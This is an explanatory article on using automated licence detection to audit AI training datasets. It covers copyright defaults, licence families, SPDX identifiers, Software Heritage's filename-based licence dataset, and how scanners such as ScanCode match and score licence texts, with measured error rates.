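# Automated licence detection as a way to audit AI training datasets

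## What licences are and what an audit of training data tries to find out

Automated licence detection uses computer programs to find licences in large collections of files and identify each one. Software companies use these programs to track the open-source components in their products, and researchers now also run them on the datasets used to train AI models. A large language model trains on trillions of words and word fragments. Developers take most of that text from the public internet, where copyright protects much of it. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-terabyte training dataset they built from only openly licensed and public-domain text. They note that developers routinely train on other people's text without payment or explicit consent, and that many rights holders have objected or sued. An audit of a training dataset tries to establish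 what permission came with each item and who gave it.

### Copyright without a licence

Copyright is automatic, so a work with no copyright notice or licence file is still protected. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, protection begins as soon as an author fixes an original work in a tangible form, for example by writing it down. It covers computer programs and blog posts as well as novels, and the work needs only a minimal degree of creativity. Registration is voluntary, although the owner of a US work has to apply for it before suing. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids its members to make protection depend on any formality. WIPO's *Summary of the Berne Convention* adds that a trade agreement binds members of the World Trade Organization to this rule even if they never joined the Convention.

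Under US law, only the copyright owner may reproduce a work, distribute copies of it, prepare derivative works or authorise others to do so. Anyone who assembles a training dataset makes copies. *No License*, a page on GitHub's licence-guidance site, explains that when code is published without a licence, nobody but the owner generally has permission to copy, modify or share it. Once other people have contributed to the code, each of them holds copyright too, and even the original author needs their permission. Publishing code on GitHub, a site where programmers host code, gives other users only limited permissions. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* states that the site's terms let them view a public repository (a project's folder of files with its history) and "fork" it, which means making their own copy on the site.

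Some uses need no licence. Works in the public domain have no copyright, either because it has expired or because it never existed, as with texts that US federal employees write as part of their jobs. Statutes also permit certain uses of protected works without the owner's consent. The exception AI developers invoke most often is the American doctrine of fair use.

A licence is the owner's permission to use a work on stated terms. The MIT licence is a short example. Its text, reproduced in SPDX's *MIT License*, grants anyone who obtains a copy of the software permission, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it, on the one condition that the copyright notice and the permission notice accompany every copy or substantial portion. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that people who leave the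 notices out may put their reuse outside the scope of the licence, and so back under default copyright. The MIT text ends with a disclaimer of warranties, including the warranty of "noninfringement", so the recipient gets no promise that the code is free of other people's rights.

### Families of licences

MIT is a permissive licence, meaning it allows almost any reuse, including in proprietary products, as long as the notices stay in place. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, dislikes the word "permissive" because it holds that all open-source licences are permissive and that the contrast makes other conditions look like restrictions. Researchers who study licences still use the word.

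A copyleft licence also permits copying and modification, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the same or compatible terms. The best-known example is the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that the project chose copyleft because a company could alter public-domain code and sell the result as a proprietary program, and the buyers would lose the freedom that the first author gave them. The release requirement applies only to works derived from the original, so a GPL program doesn't affect the licence of an unrelated program on the same disk. Most copyleft licences impose the requirement only on people who distribute copies, but a variant of the GPL, the Affero GPL, extends it to operators who let others use the software over a network.

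Authors often choose a Creative Commons licence for texts, pictures and other works that are not software. CC BY requires credit. CC BY-SA adds a copyleft-like duty to share adaptations on the same terms, while the NC variants exclude commercial use and the ND variants exclude sharing altered versions. With CC0, the owner waives copyright as far as the law allows. Kandpal and colleagues accepted CC BY, CC BY-SA and CC0 but rejected everything marked NC or ND, because they followed a definition of "open" that requires permission to use, modify and share a work for any purpose. An auditor who records only "Creative Commons" therefore can't tell whether a work meets that definition.

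The newest family of licences was written for AI models and datasets. The Responsible AI License (RAIL) adds restrictions on use to the usual terms, such as a ban on using the model for surveillance or to generate misinformation. These restrictions disqualify it as an open-source licence under the Open Source Initiative's rules, which forbid any limit on the purpose of use. They also complicate automatic checking. Lawyers and engineers have long used tables that show which software licences are compatible, and *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) extends these tables to cover obligations specific to machine-learning licences.

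### Texts, notices, identifiers and blobs

Licence texts, licence notices and copyright notices are easy to confuse. The *licence text* is the full wording of a licence. A *licence notice* is a short statement of which licence applies, such as "This project is under the MIT licence" in a project's README file (its introductory page). A *copyright notice* names the rights holder, as in "Copyright 2020 Jane Doe", and grants no permissions. A repository can contain any one of these without the others. Jewitt and colleagues argue that a bare "MIT" label leaves the legal scope of the grant unclear, because the permission and its conditions are in the licence text.

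People write the names of licences in many ways ("GPL v3", "GNU GPL 3.0"), which makes licences hard to count. SPDX, an open standard under the Linux Foundation, therefore assigns each common licence a short *SPDX identifier*. For instance, GPL-3.0-only means version 3 of the GPL and no later version. SPDX's list held more than 690 licences and exceptions in June 2025, according to its *Overview*. The *Overview* tells users to apply an identifier only if their licence's text matches the text on the list.

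A file's name says little about its contents, so files need a more reliable identifier. A *hash* is a short string computed from the bytes of a file. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a different one. A *blob* is one exact sequence of bytes, identified by its hash, regardless of how many files contain it or what they are called. *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Montes-Leon and colleagues, 2023) reports that one blob, a version of the GPL text, occurs under 662 different file names, including "COPYING" and "a2ps.license", in Software Heritage, the largest public archive of source code. Different blobs can also have the same legal content, for example when somebody adds an empty line at the end of a licence. Software Heritage gives every file, directory and commit (a recorded change to a project) a permanent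 identifier computed from its content, called a *SWHID*, so that researchers can be certain they are discussing the same object.

### Where licence information usually sits

Most programmers put the licence text for their source code in a file called LICENSE, or something similar, in the top folder of the repository, and some only mention the licence in the README. The GNU Project also asks authors to put a notice in each source file. SPDX recommends a one-line identifier there, so that the information stays with the file when somebody copies it out of its project. Many programmers do none of this. Jewitt and colleagues cite a study by Riehle and colleagues in which 34% of GitHub repositories had no LICENSE file.

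AI developers usually get datasets through hubs, the dominant one being Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, the uploader enters a licence label in the metadata at the top of the dataset's description page, or "card", and the site displays that label. The dataset doesn't always come with a LICENSE file. Even an accurate label may cover less than it seems to, because many datasets are compilations of other people's work. For example, the publishers of Dolma and FineWeb, two large collections of web text, released them under ODC-By. This is a *collection licence*, which applies to the compilation but not to the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright.

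Only a small fraction of web content is openly licensed, and web pages have no standard place to state a licence. The publisher may have put a Creative Commons badge or link at the foot of the page, or terms of use on a different page that the crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically in bulk, never fetched. A Creative Commons marker may also apply only to a single photograph, while the text around it is fully protected by copyright. For this reason, Kandpal and colleagues checked the largest sites by hand after searching for such markers.

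Large training corpora mix these materials, so the rules differ by source. The Common Pile draws on 30 sources. Posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange are under CC BY-SA because of the network's policy, while comments on GitHub take the licence of their repository. The preprint server arXiv releases every abstract under CC0 but lets authors choose the licence of the full paper, so one article can have two licences. A corpus keeps this information only if whoever compiles it records the licence with each document. Kandpal and colleagues say that Common Corpus, a collection of similar size, does not do this for all its sources. For those documents, an auditor has to look for the licence at the original source, if it still exists.

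### Three questions about one file

Suppose Jane Doe writes a file in 2020 and publishes it in a project under GPL-3.0-only. Two years later, another programmer copies the file into a new repository, deletes the notice at the top and adds a LICENSE file with the MIT text. A company building a training corpus downloads the second repository and records the file as MIT.

The publisher declared the MIT licence, so a program that reports MIT as the declared licence is correct. The SPDX specification defines the *declared licence* as the one that the software's creators, or whoever packaged it, have stated. It prefers the creators' declaration where there is one, but in this case the packager's statement is the only one in the repository.

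An auditor has to check whether the publisher had the right to grant the licence. Here the programmer did not, because Doe's permission to copy and modify the file under the GPL did not include offering it to others on looser terms. This is *licence laundering*, the redistribution of a work under terms that its rights holder did not grant. It can happen without bad faith, for example when an employee publishes code written at work without realising that US law generally treats the employer as the owner. To find such cases, an auditor needs the file's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and who has handled it. Kandpal and colleagues say that laundering is notoriously hard to identify exhaustively, and they left out entire sources, including a large collection of YouTube transcripts, where they could not be confident that the licence information came from the copyright holder.

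Doe's older copy is strong evidence but not proof, because she might have offered the file under a choice of two licences or given the programmer separate permission by email. The auditor has to weigh these possibilities and settle on a *concluded licence*, SPDX's term for the licence that, on the evidence, actually applies. If nothing suggests a second grant, that would be GPL-3.0-only. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* describes licence compliance as a problem of interpretation rather than a simple technical check, and moving from a declared to a concluded licence is an example of that interpretation.

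Neither label settles whether it is lawful to train a model on the file. If fair use or a similar exception covers the training, the company needs no licence, and the false MIT label does no harm on this point. American judges decide fair use case by case and have so far reached different results on AI training. If no exception applies, the company needs Doe's permission. The only permission she has given is the GPL, so the company must work out what the GPL's conditions require of someone who trains a model, which is a hard question. If the MIT label were correct, the company would be in a much better position, though it would still have to meet the notice condition wherever that applies. Kandpal and colleagues also concede that an author who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind, even if most such licences are worded broadly enough to cover new media and formats.

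### The stages of an audit

Auditors begin by *collecting* the files likely to contain licence information, usually by searching for names such as LICENSE or COPYING. They then *identify* the licence in each file with a *scanner*, a program that compares the file with known licence texts and notices and lists the matches. Next they *assign* licences to the material itself, since a single LICENSE file may govern thousands of source files, some of which may have their own notices. They *trace* an item by looking for earlier copies elsewhere and comparing the terms. Finally they *report* the declared and concluded licences with the evidence for each. They list items that have no licence separately from items on which they could reach no conclusion, and SPDX provides a different value for each group. In Doe's case the first three stages all lead to MIT, and only tracing can reveal the GPL. A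 search for files with the same hash would miss the earlier copy, because the programmer changed the bytes by deleting the notice.

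## Finding licence files by their names

Confirming that a file contains a licence requires reading it, and Software Heritage holds billions of files, so researchers narrow the search by file name. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues chose this method for the Software Heritage licence dataset partly for convenience, since they could search names in a database without opening any files. They also expected it to catch most licence files, because programmers follow a strong convention for naming them. The Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation have recommended names such as LICENSE and COPYING for decades, and GitHub offers to generate a LICENSE file for each new repository.

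In *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?*, Hora, Montandon and Costa (2026) listed the files in 10,000 randomly chosen GitHub repositories that were active in 2026 and had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Of these, 73.1% had a file named exactly LICENSE, 10.6% had LICENSE.txt and 4.4% had COPYING. Of the sampled repositories that already existed in 2016, only 50.8% had a LICENSE file at that time, while 12.7% had a COPYING file.

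### The pattern and the query

*A Large-scale Dataset of (Open Source) License Text Variants* (Zacchiroli, 2022) gives the search pattern for the 2021 edition of the dataset. The pattern is a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings, and has three bracketed parts in a row.

The long bracket in the middle, `(copying|licen(c|s)(e|ing)|notice|copyright|disclaimer|authors)`, holds the words to look for. Upright bars separate the alternatives, so "license" and "licensing" may be spelt with an *s* or a *c*. The bracket before it, `([a-z0-9._-]+\.)?`, allows a prefix that ends in a dot, so a2ps.license matches. The last bracket, `(\.[a-z0-9\._-]+)?$`, allows an ending that begins with a dot, as in LICENSE.txt or COPYING.GPL3. The question marks make the prefix and the ending optional, and the dollar sign stands for the end of the name. Many projects that offer a choice of licences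 use names like LICENSE-MIT, which doesn't match because a hyphen follows the key word. The plural LICENSES doesn't match either.

Software Heritage's *Source code for swh.datasets.luigi.blobs_datasets* contains the current query. The query converts every name to lower case and adds a marker for the start of the name, so the whole name has to fit the pattern. MIT-LICENSE therefore also fails to match.

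Software Heritage stores each directory as a list of entries, each pairing a name with the hash of a file's content. The query searches all the file entries for names that fit, drops repeated pairs of name and hash, and takes a second hash for each file from another table. The result has three columns: the SWHID, the second hash (a plain SHA-1) and the file name. Both hashes are useful because the SWHID follows Git, the version-control system, which adds a few bytes to the content before hashing it, while anyone can compute the plain SHA-1 from the bare file with a standard tool. Finally, a program downloads each blob once and recomputes its hash to check the copy.

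Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues made the query cover subfolders as well as the top folder of each project, because part of a project can have a different licence from the whole.

### One copy of each file, with links back

The dataset contains each blob only once. For example, one blob containing the text of GPL version 3 is a single file in the dataset, although it occurs in 2,822,260 *origins*, Software Heritage's term for places that distribute source code, such as a Git repository or a package in a registry.

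Removing the duplicates makes the collection small enough to download, but it also separates each licence from the projects that use it. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues restored part of the connection using the archive's structure, in which origins lead to commits, commits to directories and directories to blobs. They followed these links backwards from each blob to find every commit and origin that contains it. They then recorded one example origin, the number of origins, the number of commits, and the earliest known commit with its date.

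In the 2021 edition, 11–12% of the blobs lacked an origin or an earliest commit, because Zacchiroli had used a copy of the link structure that did not match the version of the archive. In the 2022 edition, only 1,254 blobs (0.02%) lack an origin. The commit dates can still be wrong, since programmers can give a Git commit any date. Some of the "earliest" commits are dated 1 January 1970, the zero point of many computer clocks.

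The example origin is an arbitrary pick from what may be millions of repositories that contain the blob. Anyone who wants the full list has to query the archive itself. An auditor of a training corpus usually starts with a repository and wants to know its licence. The dataset can't be used to look that up, but it can serve as a reference collection of licence files.

### A deliberately loose pattern

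Zacchiroli made the pattern loose on purpose, because users who don't want the AUTHORS files can quickly filter them out by name. If the pattern left out a name they needed, they would have to search the whole archive again and download the extra files.

The pattern also matches many irrelevant files, because license.py fits it as well as license.txt does. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues found Python code for loading a list of authors, an expired licence key for some program, and a file containing only the words "This is love". They had to leave out one file called AUTHORS because it was a 313-megabyte archive of source code.

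The first edition, in 2019, had 3.4 million files. The 2021 edition had 6,482,295 and the April 2022 edition had 6,859,189. The filename pattern did not change between these two editions, so the extra 377,000 files reflect another year of crawling and new sources added to the archive. Software Heritage's *License blobs* (2022) offers a later edition of 16.4 GiB, from an export of 7 December 2022; Software Heritage gives 15.2 GiB for the April edition. Software Heritage's *Datasets based on the 2024-12-06 export* (2024) lists six datasets, none of which is a collection of licence files.

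### What the files contain

To find out what the pattern had matched, Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues drew 8,102 files at random from the April 2022 edition. Two of the researchers read the files, at about a hundred an hour, and a third helped settle the cases they still disagreed on after discussion.

| Content of the file | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of one licence | 4,608 | 56.87% |
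| Several licence texts or notices | 713 | 8.80% |
| A single licence notice | 579 | 7.14% |
| No licensing information | 2,202 | 27.17% |

If the aim is to find licensing information of any kind, the pattern has a *precision* (the share of reported cases that are true) of about 73%. On a subset of 399 files, the two readers' agreement on the type of file was 0.756 before discussion and 0.898 after, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The categories are therefore fairly dependable, though the readers had to discuss the borderline cases.

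The readers counted any complete statement of terms as a licence text, even "All rights reserved" with an address for enquiries, so the 56.87% includes some files that give the public no permission. Many of the files with several licences are inventories that Debian, a Linux distribution, keeps for each of its packages; 294 files in the sample had Debian's format. Other files contradict themselves. One offers a program under version 3 of the GPL, "which is displayed below", but the text below is the Lesser GPL, a different licence with weaker copyleft.

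These shares count each blob once, whether it occurs in one repository or two million. The proportion of real licences among licence-named files in an ordinary set of repositories is probably higher, because people copy standard licences far more often than stray files.

If the 56.87% rate holds across the whole collection, about 3.9 million files each contain one full licence text. The paper reports a margin of error of 1.07 percentage points at 99% confidence, but its formula gives about 1.4 points at that level, or roughly 97,000 files either way.

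### Known licences in the collection

Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues also compared the collection with ScanCode LicenseDB, the open-source scanner ScanCode's list of licences and the largest public one that they knew of. They hashed the list's 1,879 texts and found exact copies of 1,847 (98.3%) in the collection. The list has since grown to more than 2,000 licences, according to AboutCode's *scancode licensedb*.

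This result shows that the collection includes nearly every licence text on the list, but it doesn't measure *recall*, the share of true cases that a method finds. A text counts as found if just one of 186 million origins ever stored it under a suitable name, and that origin could be a licence scanner's own library of reference texts. Suppose a thousand projects use some rare licence, and 999 of them state it only in the README while the last one has a LICENSE file. The comparison would count this licence as found, but a search by name would find it in only one of the thousand projects. To measure recall over repositories, researchers would have to draw a random sample of repositories, look everywhere in each one for a statement of the licence, and count how many of those statements the pattern catches.

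### Why there are millions of variants

In 2022 SPDX listed about 500 licences, far fewer than the 3.9 million licence texts. Most of the variety comes from the copyright line. The MIT licence is short, and programmers usually put their own name and the year at the top of the same file, so nearly every author creates a new blob. Authors who use the GPL generally leave its text unchanged and put their copyright notices in other files, as the licence recommends. In the sample, ScanCode labelled 3,031 of 4,248 licences (71%) as variants of MIT, compared with 128 for versions 2 and 3 of the GPL together. The number of blobs therefore measures how often people alter a licence file and is a poor guide to how many projects use the licence.

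Even the text of the GPL has variants. The GPL version 3 text on ScanCode's list occurs in 903,164 repositories, far fewer than the 2.8 million origins of the copy mentioned above. An auditor who searched only for the hash of the reference text would miss most uses of the licence.

Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues tried to measure how much of the variety is cosmetic. They removed spaces, one-line copyright notices and differences in capitalisation from the plain-text files in the sample, which left 4,371 different texts. The paper compares this number with 6,783 plain-text files in one place and with all 8,102 files in the sample in another, and uses the larger base to estimate that the whole collection would shrink to about 3.7 million texts. Since they normalised only the plain-text files, 6,783 looks like the right base, which would make the reduction 36% instead of 46%. The counts also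 include stray files, so they do not show how many licences differ in substance.

Some small differences do matter. The sample included a file with only the beginning of GPL version 2, and a single added "not" could reverse a permission. A program that strips out spaces and copyright lines can safely merge two files only if the rest of the wording is the same.

### World of Code's search by path

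*The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) uses a licence dataset built on World of Code, another very large, searchable collection of public code. For that dataset, researchers took every file with "license" anywhere in its path, including folder names, compared the contents with known licences, and arrived at 5.5 million distinct licence blobs. This total is not directly comparable with Software Heritage's 6.9 million, which counts every file with a suitable name. If 73% of those files contain licensing information, the comparable number is about 5 million.

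The two rules miss different files. A search of paths finds LICENSE-MIT, as well as MIT.txt in a folder called "licenses", both of which Software Heritage's pattern misses. But it misses COPYING and NOTICE files unless a folder name contains "license", and a literal search for that word also misses the British spelling LICENCE. It also returns irrelevant files of its own, such as program files in a folder for licence management, which the comparison of contents has to remove.

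World of Code's dataset also maps projects to licences, with the dates of the commits. This is closer to what an auditor of training data needs, because projects change their licences and the auditor wants to know which terms a repository declared when the corpus builders copied it. However, the map doesn't show which files a licence covers, and a licence text in a subfolder may belong to a bundled library.

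### What a search by name misses

A search for file names such as LICENSE misses the licence notices and SPDX identifiers at the top of source files. Zacchiroli accepted this gap because the dataset was meant for studying full licence texts. The gap matters more to an auditor, because a header may contradict the LICENSE file in the top folder.

Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues left out README files because most of their text has nothing to do with licensing. Software Heritage's current code has a separate query for README files, so researchers could collect them in the same way. Another gap is package manifests, which describe a package to the software that installs it and often have a field for the licence. Hora and colleagues found the JavaScript manifest, package.json, in a third of their repositories.

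Unusual filenames affect the collection of texts less than they affect a survey of repositories. If one project saves the GPL as gpl.txt and another saves an identical copy as COPYING, the dataset still contains the blob. The count of origins includes both projects because it looks for the blob under any name. An auditor can recover some missed cases in the same way, by searching a repository for files whose hashes match known licence files. This works well for licences that people copy unaltered, but poorly for MIT files, which have individual copyright lines.

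The thorough remedy is to scan every file. NLnet's *Massive FOSS scan* describes a project, under way since June 2024, to run ScanCode on all of Software Heritage's more than 20 billion unique source files. Software Heritage's *License detection* lists the steps, starting with test batches to estimate computing time and storage. By October 2025 the project had reached a preliminary experiment on a 10,000-core cluster, according to Software Heritage's *It takes a Kraken to scan billions of source files* (2025). The full scan is to run on Adastra, a French supercomputer.

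### How many repositories have no licence file

Published rates of projects without a licence range from about a tenth to more than four fifths, mainly because researchers have looked at different sets of projects. Using World of Code's map, Jahanshahi and colleagues found no formal licence in 83% of 131 million projects. They contrast this with the 10.51% that Cui and colleagues (2023) reported for 16,341 GitHub repositories with more than 1,000 stars, and the 21.12% that Wu and colleagues (2024) reported for 3.5 million projects in five package registries. Popular projects and published packages have users who ask about the licence, whereas most public repositories are small or inactive, so their owners have less reason to think about it.

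Other broad counts are close to the high figure. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) cites a 2015 GitHub analysis in which only about 20% of repositories had a licence. *Recipe for Discovery* (2025) found no explicit licence in over 70% of repositories connected with the University of California's ten campuses, many of them probably student work or small research projects. The rate for a training corpus will depend on how its builders chose their repositories. A corpus of popular projects may contain little unlicensed code, while one that covers all of GitHub will consist largely of repositories without a licence file unless somebody filters them out.

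The high figures are also upper limits, since they count every failure to find a licence as an absence. World of Code's search treats a project with only a COPYING file as unlicensed, and *Recipe for Discovery* warns that GitHub's API sometimes fails to retrieve a licence that exists. If no filename indicates a licence, an auditor should therefore check the README, the manifest and the source headers before recording the repository as unlicensed.

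## Identifying a licence from its text

Most licence files are copies of a few standard texts, so a scanner can usually identify a licence by comparing the file with a library of known ones. The comparison has to ignore a new copyright line or a different layout, because these leave the terms unchanged. Scanners do this well, but they often miss an added clause that forbids commercial use, which they should detect even if it is only one sentence long.

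### From file to licence in ScanCode

ScanCode, which supplied the licence labels in the Software Heritage dataset, has a library of about 2,100 full licence texts and 32,000 shorter notices, mentions and variants, according to its *FAQs*. Each entry is a *rule*, a text file with a header that names the licence to report when a scanned file contains the text. In an example from ScanCode's *How to add new license rules for enhanced detection*, a rule for the line "The MIT License (MIT) + Apache 2.0" makes the program report both licences. A rule can also mark phrases that must be present for the rule to apply. False-positive rules cover wording that resembles a licence statement but isn't one.

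ScanCode first extracts the text of a file and splits it into words, or *tokens*. "License: Apache-2.0" becomes four tokens, because hyphens and full stops separate words as spaces do. ScanCode then replaces each word with a number, since computers compare numbers faster than strings. According to Li's *Add/reorganize sections #2246*, an update to the program's technical notes, it also separates common "junk" words from those that help distinguish one licence from another. It processes long files in sections. A new section starts after four or more lines that are blank or contain only junk, according to *Selecting Incorrect Scan Cases*, the documentation of scancode-analyzer, an add-on that looks for scanning errors.

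ScanCode looks for exact matches in three ways. It computes a hash of all the file's tokens and compares it with the hashes of the rules, which works only if the file contains one rule's text and nothing else. It looks for lines with SPDX identifiers. It also uses an Aho–Corasick automaton, a standard technique for finding thousands of phrases in a single pass, to find rules that occur word for word inside a longer file. An MIT licence file with the author's name at the top fails the hash test, but the automaton can still find the permission text below the name.

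If the wording differs from every rule, ScanCode looks for approximate matches. Because alignment is slow, it first compares sets of words to pick out the rules that have most in common with the file. It then aligns the file with each of these candidates to find the stretches that agree. Finally, it merges overlapping matches and discards those that are too short or too scattered.

A program described on pkg.go.dev uses ScanCode's library but only exact matching, and it passes 1,535 of 1,786 cases (86%) from ScanCode's test suites. This gives some idea of how much approximate matching contributes. The cases are not a random sample of files, so the percentage can't be read as an accuracy rate for ordinary repositories.

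For each match, ScanCode reports the licence, the lines where it found the text, the *coverage* and a *score*. Coverage is the percentage of the rule's words that the file contains. The score is the coverage multiplied by the rule's *relevance*, a weight of up to 100% stored with the rule. If a file contains 180 of the 200 words in a rule with full relevance, the coverage and the score are both 90. Extra words in the middle of the matched text reduce the score further. When several matches belong to the same licence statement, ScanCode combines their scores and gives longer matches more weight.

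By default, ScanCode reports every match, however low its score. ScanCode's *Basic Options* describes a setting for a minimum score and another that puts square brackets around any unmatched words in a passage. In the documentation's example, a licence file from the Bouncy Castle project, the brackets surround the copyright line but not the MIT wording below it. An auditor can use the brackets to check a near match without reading the whole licence.

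### What a score of 100 means

In an example from its documentation, ScanCode scans a file that describes a program called Foo and adds "Licensed under the GPL." These four words completely match a four-word rule, so the score is 100. ScanCode reports GPL-1.0-or-later because the sentence names no version, and the GPL lets recipients choose any version in that case. A sentence in a project's history such as "Version 1 was licensed under the GPL" contains the same four words but suggests that the licence has since changed.

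The score therefore measures how closely a passage fits a rule, not which files the licence covers or whether the project still uses it. The licence file of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is an extreme case. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Small Changes, Big Trouble* that the file in version 2.7.1 has more than 8,850 lines because it includes the licences of hundreds of components by other developers. A scanner could match many of these texts perfectly, but only PyTorch's own licence applies to the code its developers wrote.

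AboutCode, the organisation behind ScanCode, has a different score for entire projects. Its *Providing Clarity on License Clarity Scoring in ScanCode* explains that a project loses 20 points if it declares a permissive licence while its code contains signs of copyleft or proprietary terms. It loses 10 points if it names several licences without making clear how they relate.

The relationship between licences is a common source of error. In SPDX notation, "MIT OR GPL-2.0-only" offers a choice, while "MIT AND GPL-2.0-only" requires the user to comply with both. In one of ScanCode's documented examples, a README describes the code as "dual-licensed" under MIT and the WTFPL, a very permissive licence. Dual licensing normally means a choice, but ScanCode reports "WTFPL AND MIT". The mistake is harmless when both licences are permissive, but if the other were the GPL, an auditor who trusted the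 result would discard code that was available under MIT.

### Winnowing

World of Code's licence dataset relies on *winnowing*, a technique often used to detect plagiarism. It reduces each document to a small set of numbers, its fingerprint, so that a computer can compare millions of files quickly. The program hashes the words of a document, slides a window along the hashes and keeps the smallest value in each window (Jahanshahi, Reid and colleagues, 2024, *OSS License Identification at Scale*).

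The opening of the MIT licence can serve as an example, with invented two-digit hashes and a window of four words:

| permission | is | hereby | granted | free | of | charge | to | any | person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 17 | 48 | 85 | 33 | 71 | 26 | 54 | 90 | 39 |

The first window holds 62, 17, 48 and 85, so the program keeps 17. The second also gives 17, the third gives 33, and the remaining four all give 26. The fingerprint is {17, 33, 26}.

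Suppose somebody changes "any person" to "any student". If the hash of "student" is 64, the last window still gives 26 and the fingerprint stays the same, although the licence now excludes most people. If the hash is 12, the last window gives 12 and the fingerprint becomes {17, 33, 26, 12}.

To compare two documents, Jahanshahi and colleagues divide the number of values that both fingerprints contain by the number that occur in either:

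S = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the example, S is 1 if "student" hashes to 64 and 3/4 if it hashes to 12. A single word has much less effect in a complete licence. If the whole MIT text had a fingerprint of 50 values, one extra value would reduce S only to 50/51, or about 98%.

Jahanshahi and colleagues compared about 10 million files with the licence lists of SPDX and the Open Source Initiative. To choose the minimum score S for accepting a match, they checked 20 files from each band of scores by hand and found meaningful differences below 80%. They split the files above 80% into eight groups by score and length, and checked 20 from each. Nearly all of these files differed from the standard text only in formatting or in unrelated extra material. Two of the 160 contained additional clauses, one with a score between 80% and 85% and the other between 85% and 90%.

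The 85% threshold excludes only one of these two files. The samples are also small for such a large collection. One group contains 4.5 million files, and finding no altered licence among 20 of them is compatible with an error rate as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The true rate is probably far lower, since most of these files are near-identical copies, but the sample is too small to confirm that.

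A second check covered entire projects. Graduate students looked up the licences of 580 projects, and measured against their answers, the method initially had a precision of 72% and a recall of 91%. The researchers then removed 50 apparent false positives because the project had vanished from GitHub or its latest version no longer contained the licence. They also removed 12 missed projects that named a licence, for example in the README, but had no licence file. These adjustments raised precision to 87% and recall to 95%. Removing the apparent false positives is reasonable, because nobody could confirm that those matches were wrong. Whether to remove the missed projects depends on the purpose of the audit, since an auditor who wants to know whether a project declares any licence would count all 12 as misses.

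### Other ways of comparing texts

GitHub identifies licences with a program called Licensee. It removes the copyright line and differences in layout, then looks for an exact match with a known licence. If there is none, it compares the sets of words in the two texts and by default requires 98% similarity. This strict threshold keeps wrong labels rare, but a standard licence with an added paragraph of explanation may get no label.

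FOSSology, a Linux Foundation project, combines several scanners. Its Nomos scanner searches for characteristic phrases with regular expressions. Its Monk scanner compares whole texts using the Jaccard index, the same ratio World of Code uses, but also considers the size of the match. This helps to separate texts that share most of their wording, such as the versions of the BSD licence. FOSSology can also run ScanCode on a file and import the result.

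The program go-license-detector first uses word counts to select a few similar licences quickly. For each candidate, it then calculates D, the number of words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Its README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, defines the similarity as 1 − D/L, where L is the number of words in the file being checked. Replacing one word in a 170-word licence gives a similarity of 99.4%.

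All these measures have trouble with the JSON licence, which consists of the MIT text plus one sentence restricting the purpose of use: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Boyter (2017), a programmer who wrote his own licence detector, points out that the two licences are almost identical by a similarity measure. A scanner can recognise the JSON licence if its library has a separate entry for it, but it can't recognise a similar restriction that is too new to be in the library.

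Google's licence classifier deals with part of this problem by rejecting a match if the texts differ in certain ways that its programmers anticipated, however similar they are overall. A copy of its code on Unplugged defines three such differences: a changed version number, certain newly introduced phrases, and a change involving "Lesser", the word that distinguishes the Lesser GPL from the GPL.

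### ScanCode's measured error

The best evidence on ScanCode's accuracy comes from the files that Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues read by hand. Among the plain-text files with exactly one full licence text, ScanCode was wrong on 121 (about 2.7%), either finding no licence or reporting one that did not match the text. The readers listed 63 licences that ScanCode had missed, and for 42 of these they could find no ScanCode identifier. The largest single cause of error was therefore licences missing from ScanCode's library, which better matching would not have fixed. ScanCode also reported 78 licences that the readers could not find in the files, most often a Unicode licence (10 cases).

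The 2.7% figure is less certain than it looks because the readers often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on errors was 0.50 before discussion and 0.59 after, compared with 0.90 on file type. ScanCode looks for any hint of a licence, so it may add a label such as "warranty disclaimer" to part of a licence that it has also identified correctly. Only a strict reader would count the extra label as a false report.

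The sample also consists mostly of easy cases, since 71% of its licences are MIT variants, which scanners rarely miss. If all 121 errors occurred in other licences, the error rate for those licences would be about 10%. That is an upper limit, since some of the false reports may have come from MIT files, but an auditor whose material contains many unusual licences can expect a rate well above 2.7%.

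The figure also leaves out files with several licences, files with only a notice and files with no licensing information. Some of the most misleading results come from these groups. ScanCode labelled a long list of credits that contained no licence as "public domain". An auditor who accepted that label would conclude that anyone may use the material freely, when its owner has granted no permission.

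Files with a single licence can be confusing too. One file introduces the text of the Lesser GPL as the GPL. ScanCode correctly reported LGPL-3.0-only for it, but also reported GPL-1.0-or-later and GPL-2.0-only. Another file breaks off near the beginning of GPL version 2. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues expect most scanners to report it as a new licence derived from the GPL. A human reader would guess that somebody had made a copying error and look for the complete text elsewhere in the project.

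Across the whole dataset, 70% of the licences ScanCode identified had a score of 100, and 15% had a score of 90 or lower. Jahanshahi and colleagues kept only results with a score of 95 or more when they added these labels to their own data. This cut-off removes many doubtful matches, but it keeps short mentions that fit a rule perfectly.

### Altered and custom licences

Xu and colleagues studied how often people change the terms of a licence. They obtained licence files for 5,990 of the 8,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Two of the researchers read every file alongside a line-by-line comparison with the closest SPDX text.

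| Type of licence file | Files |
|---|---|
| Standard licence, with at most insignificant changes | 5,869 |
| Two or more licences | 33 |
| Standard licence with changed terms | 18 |
| Custom licence | 69 |

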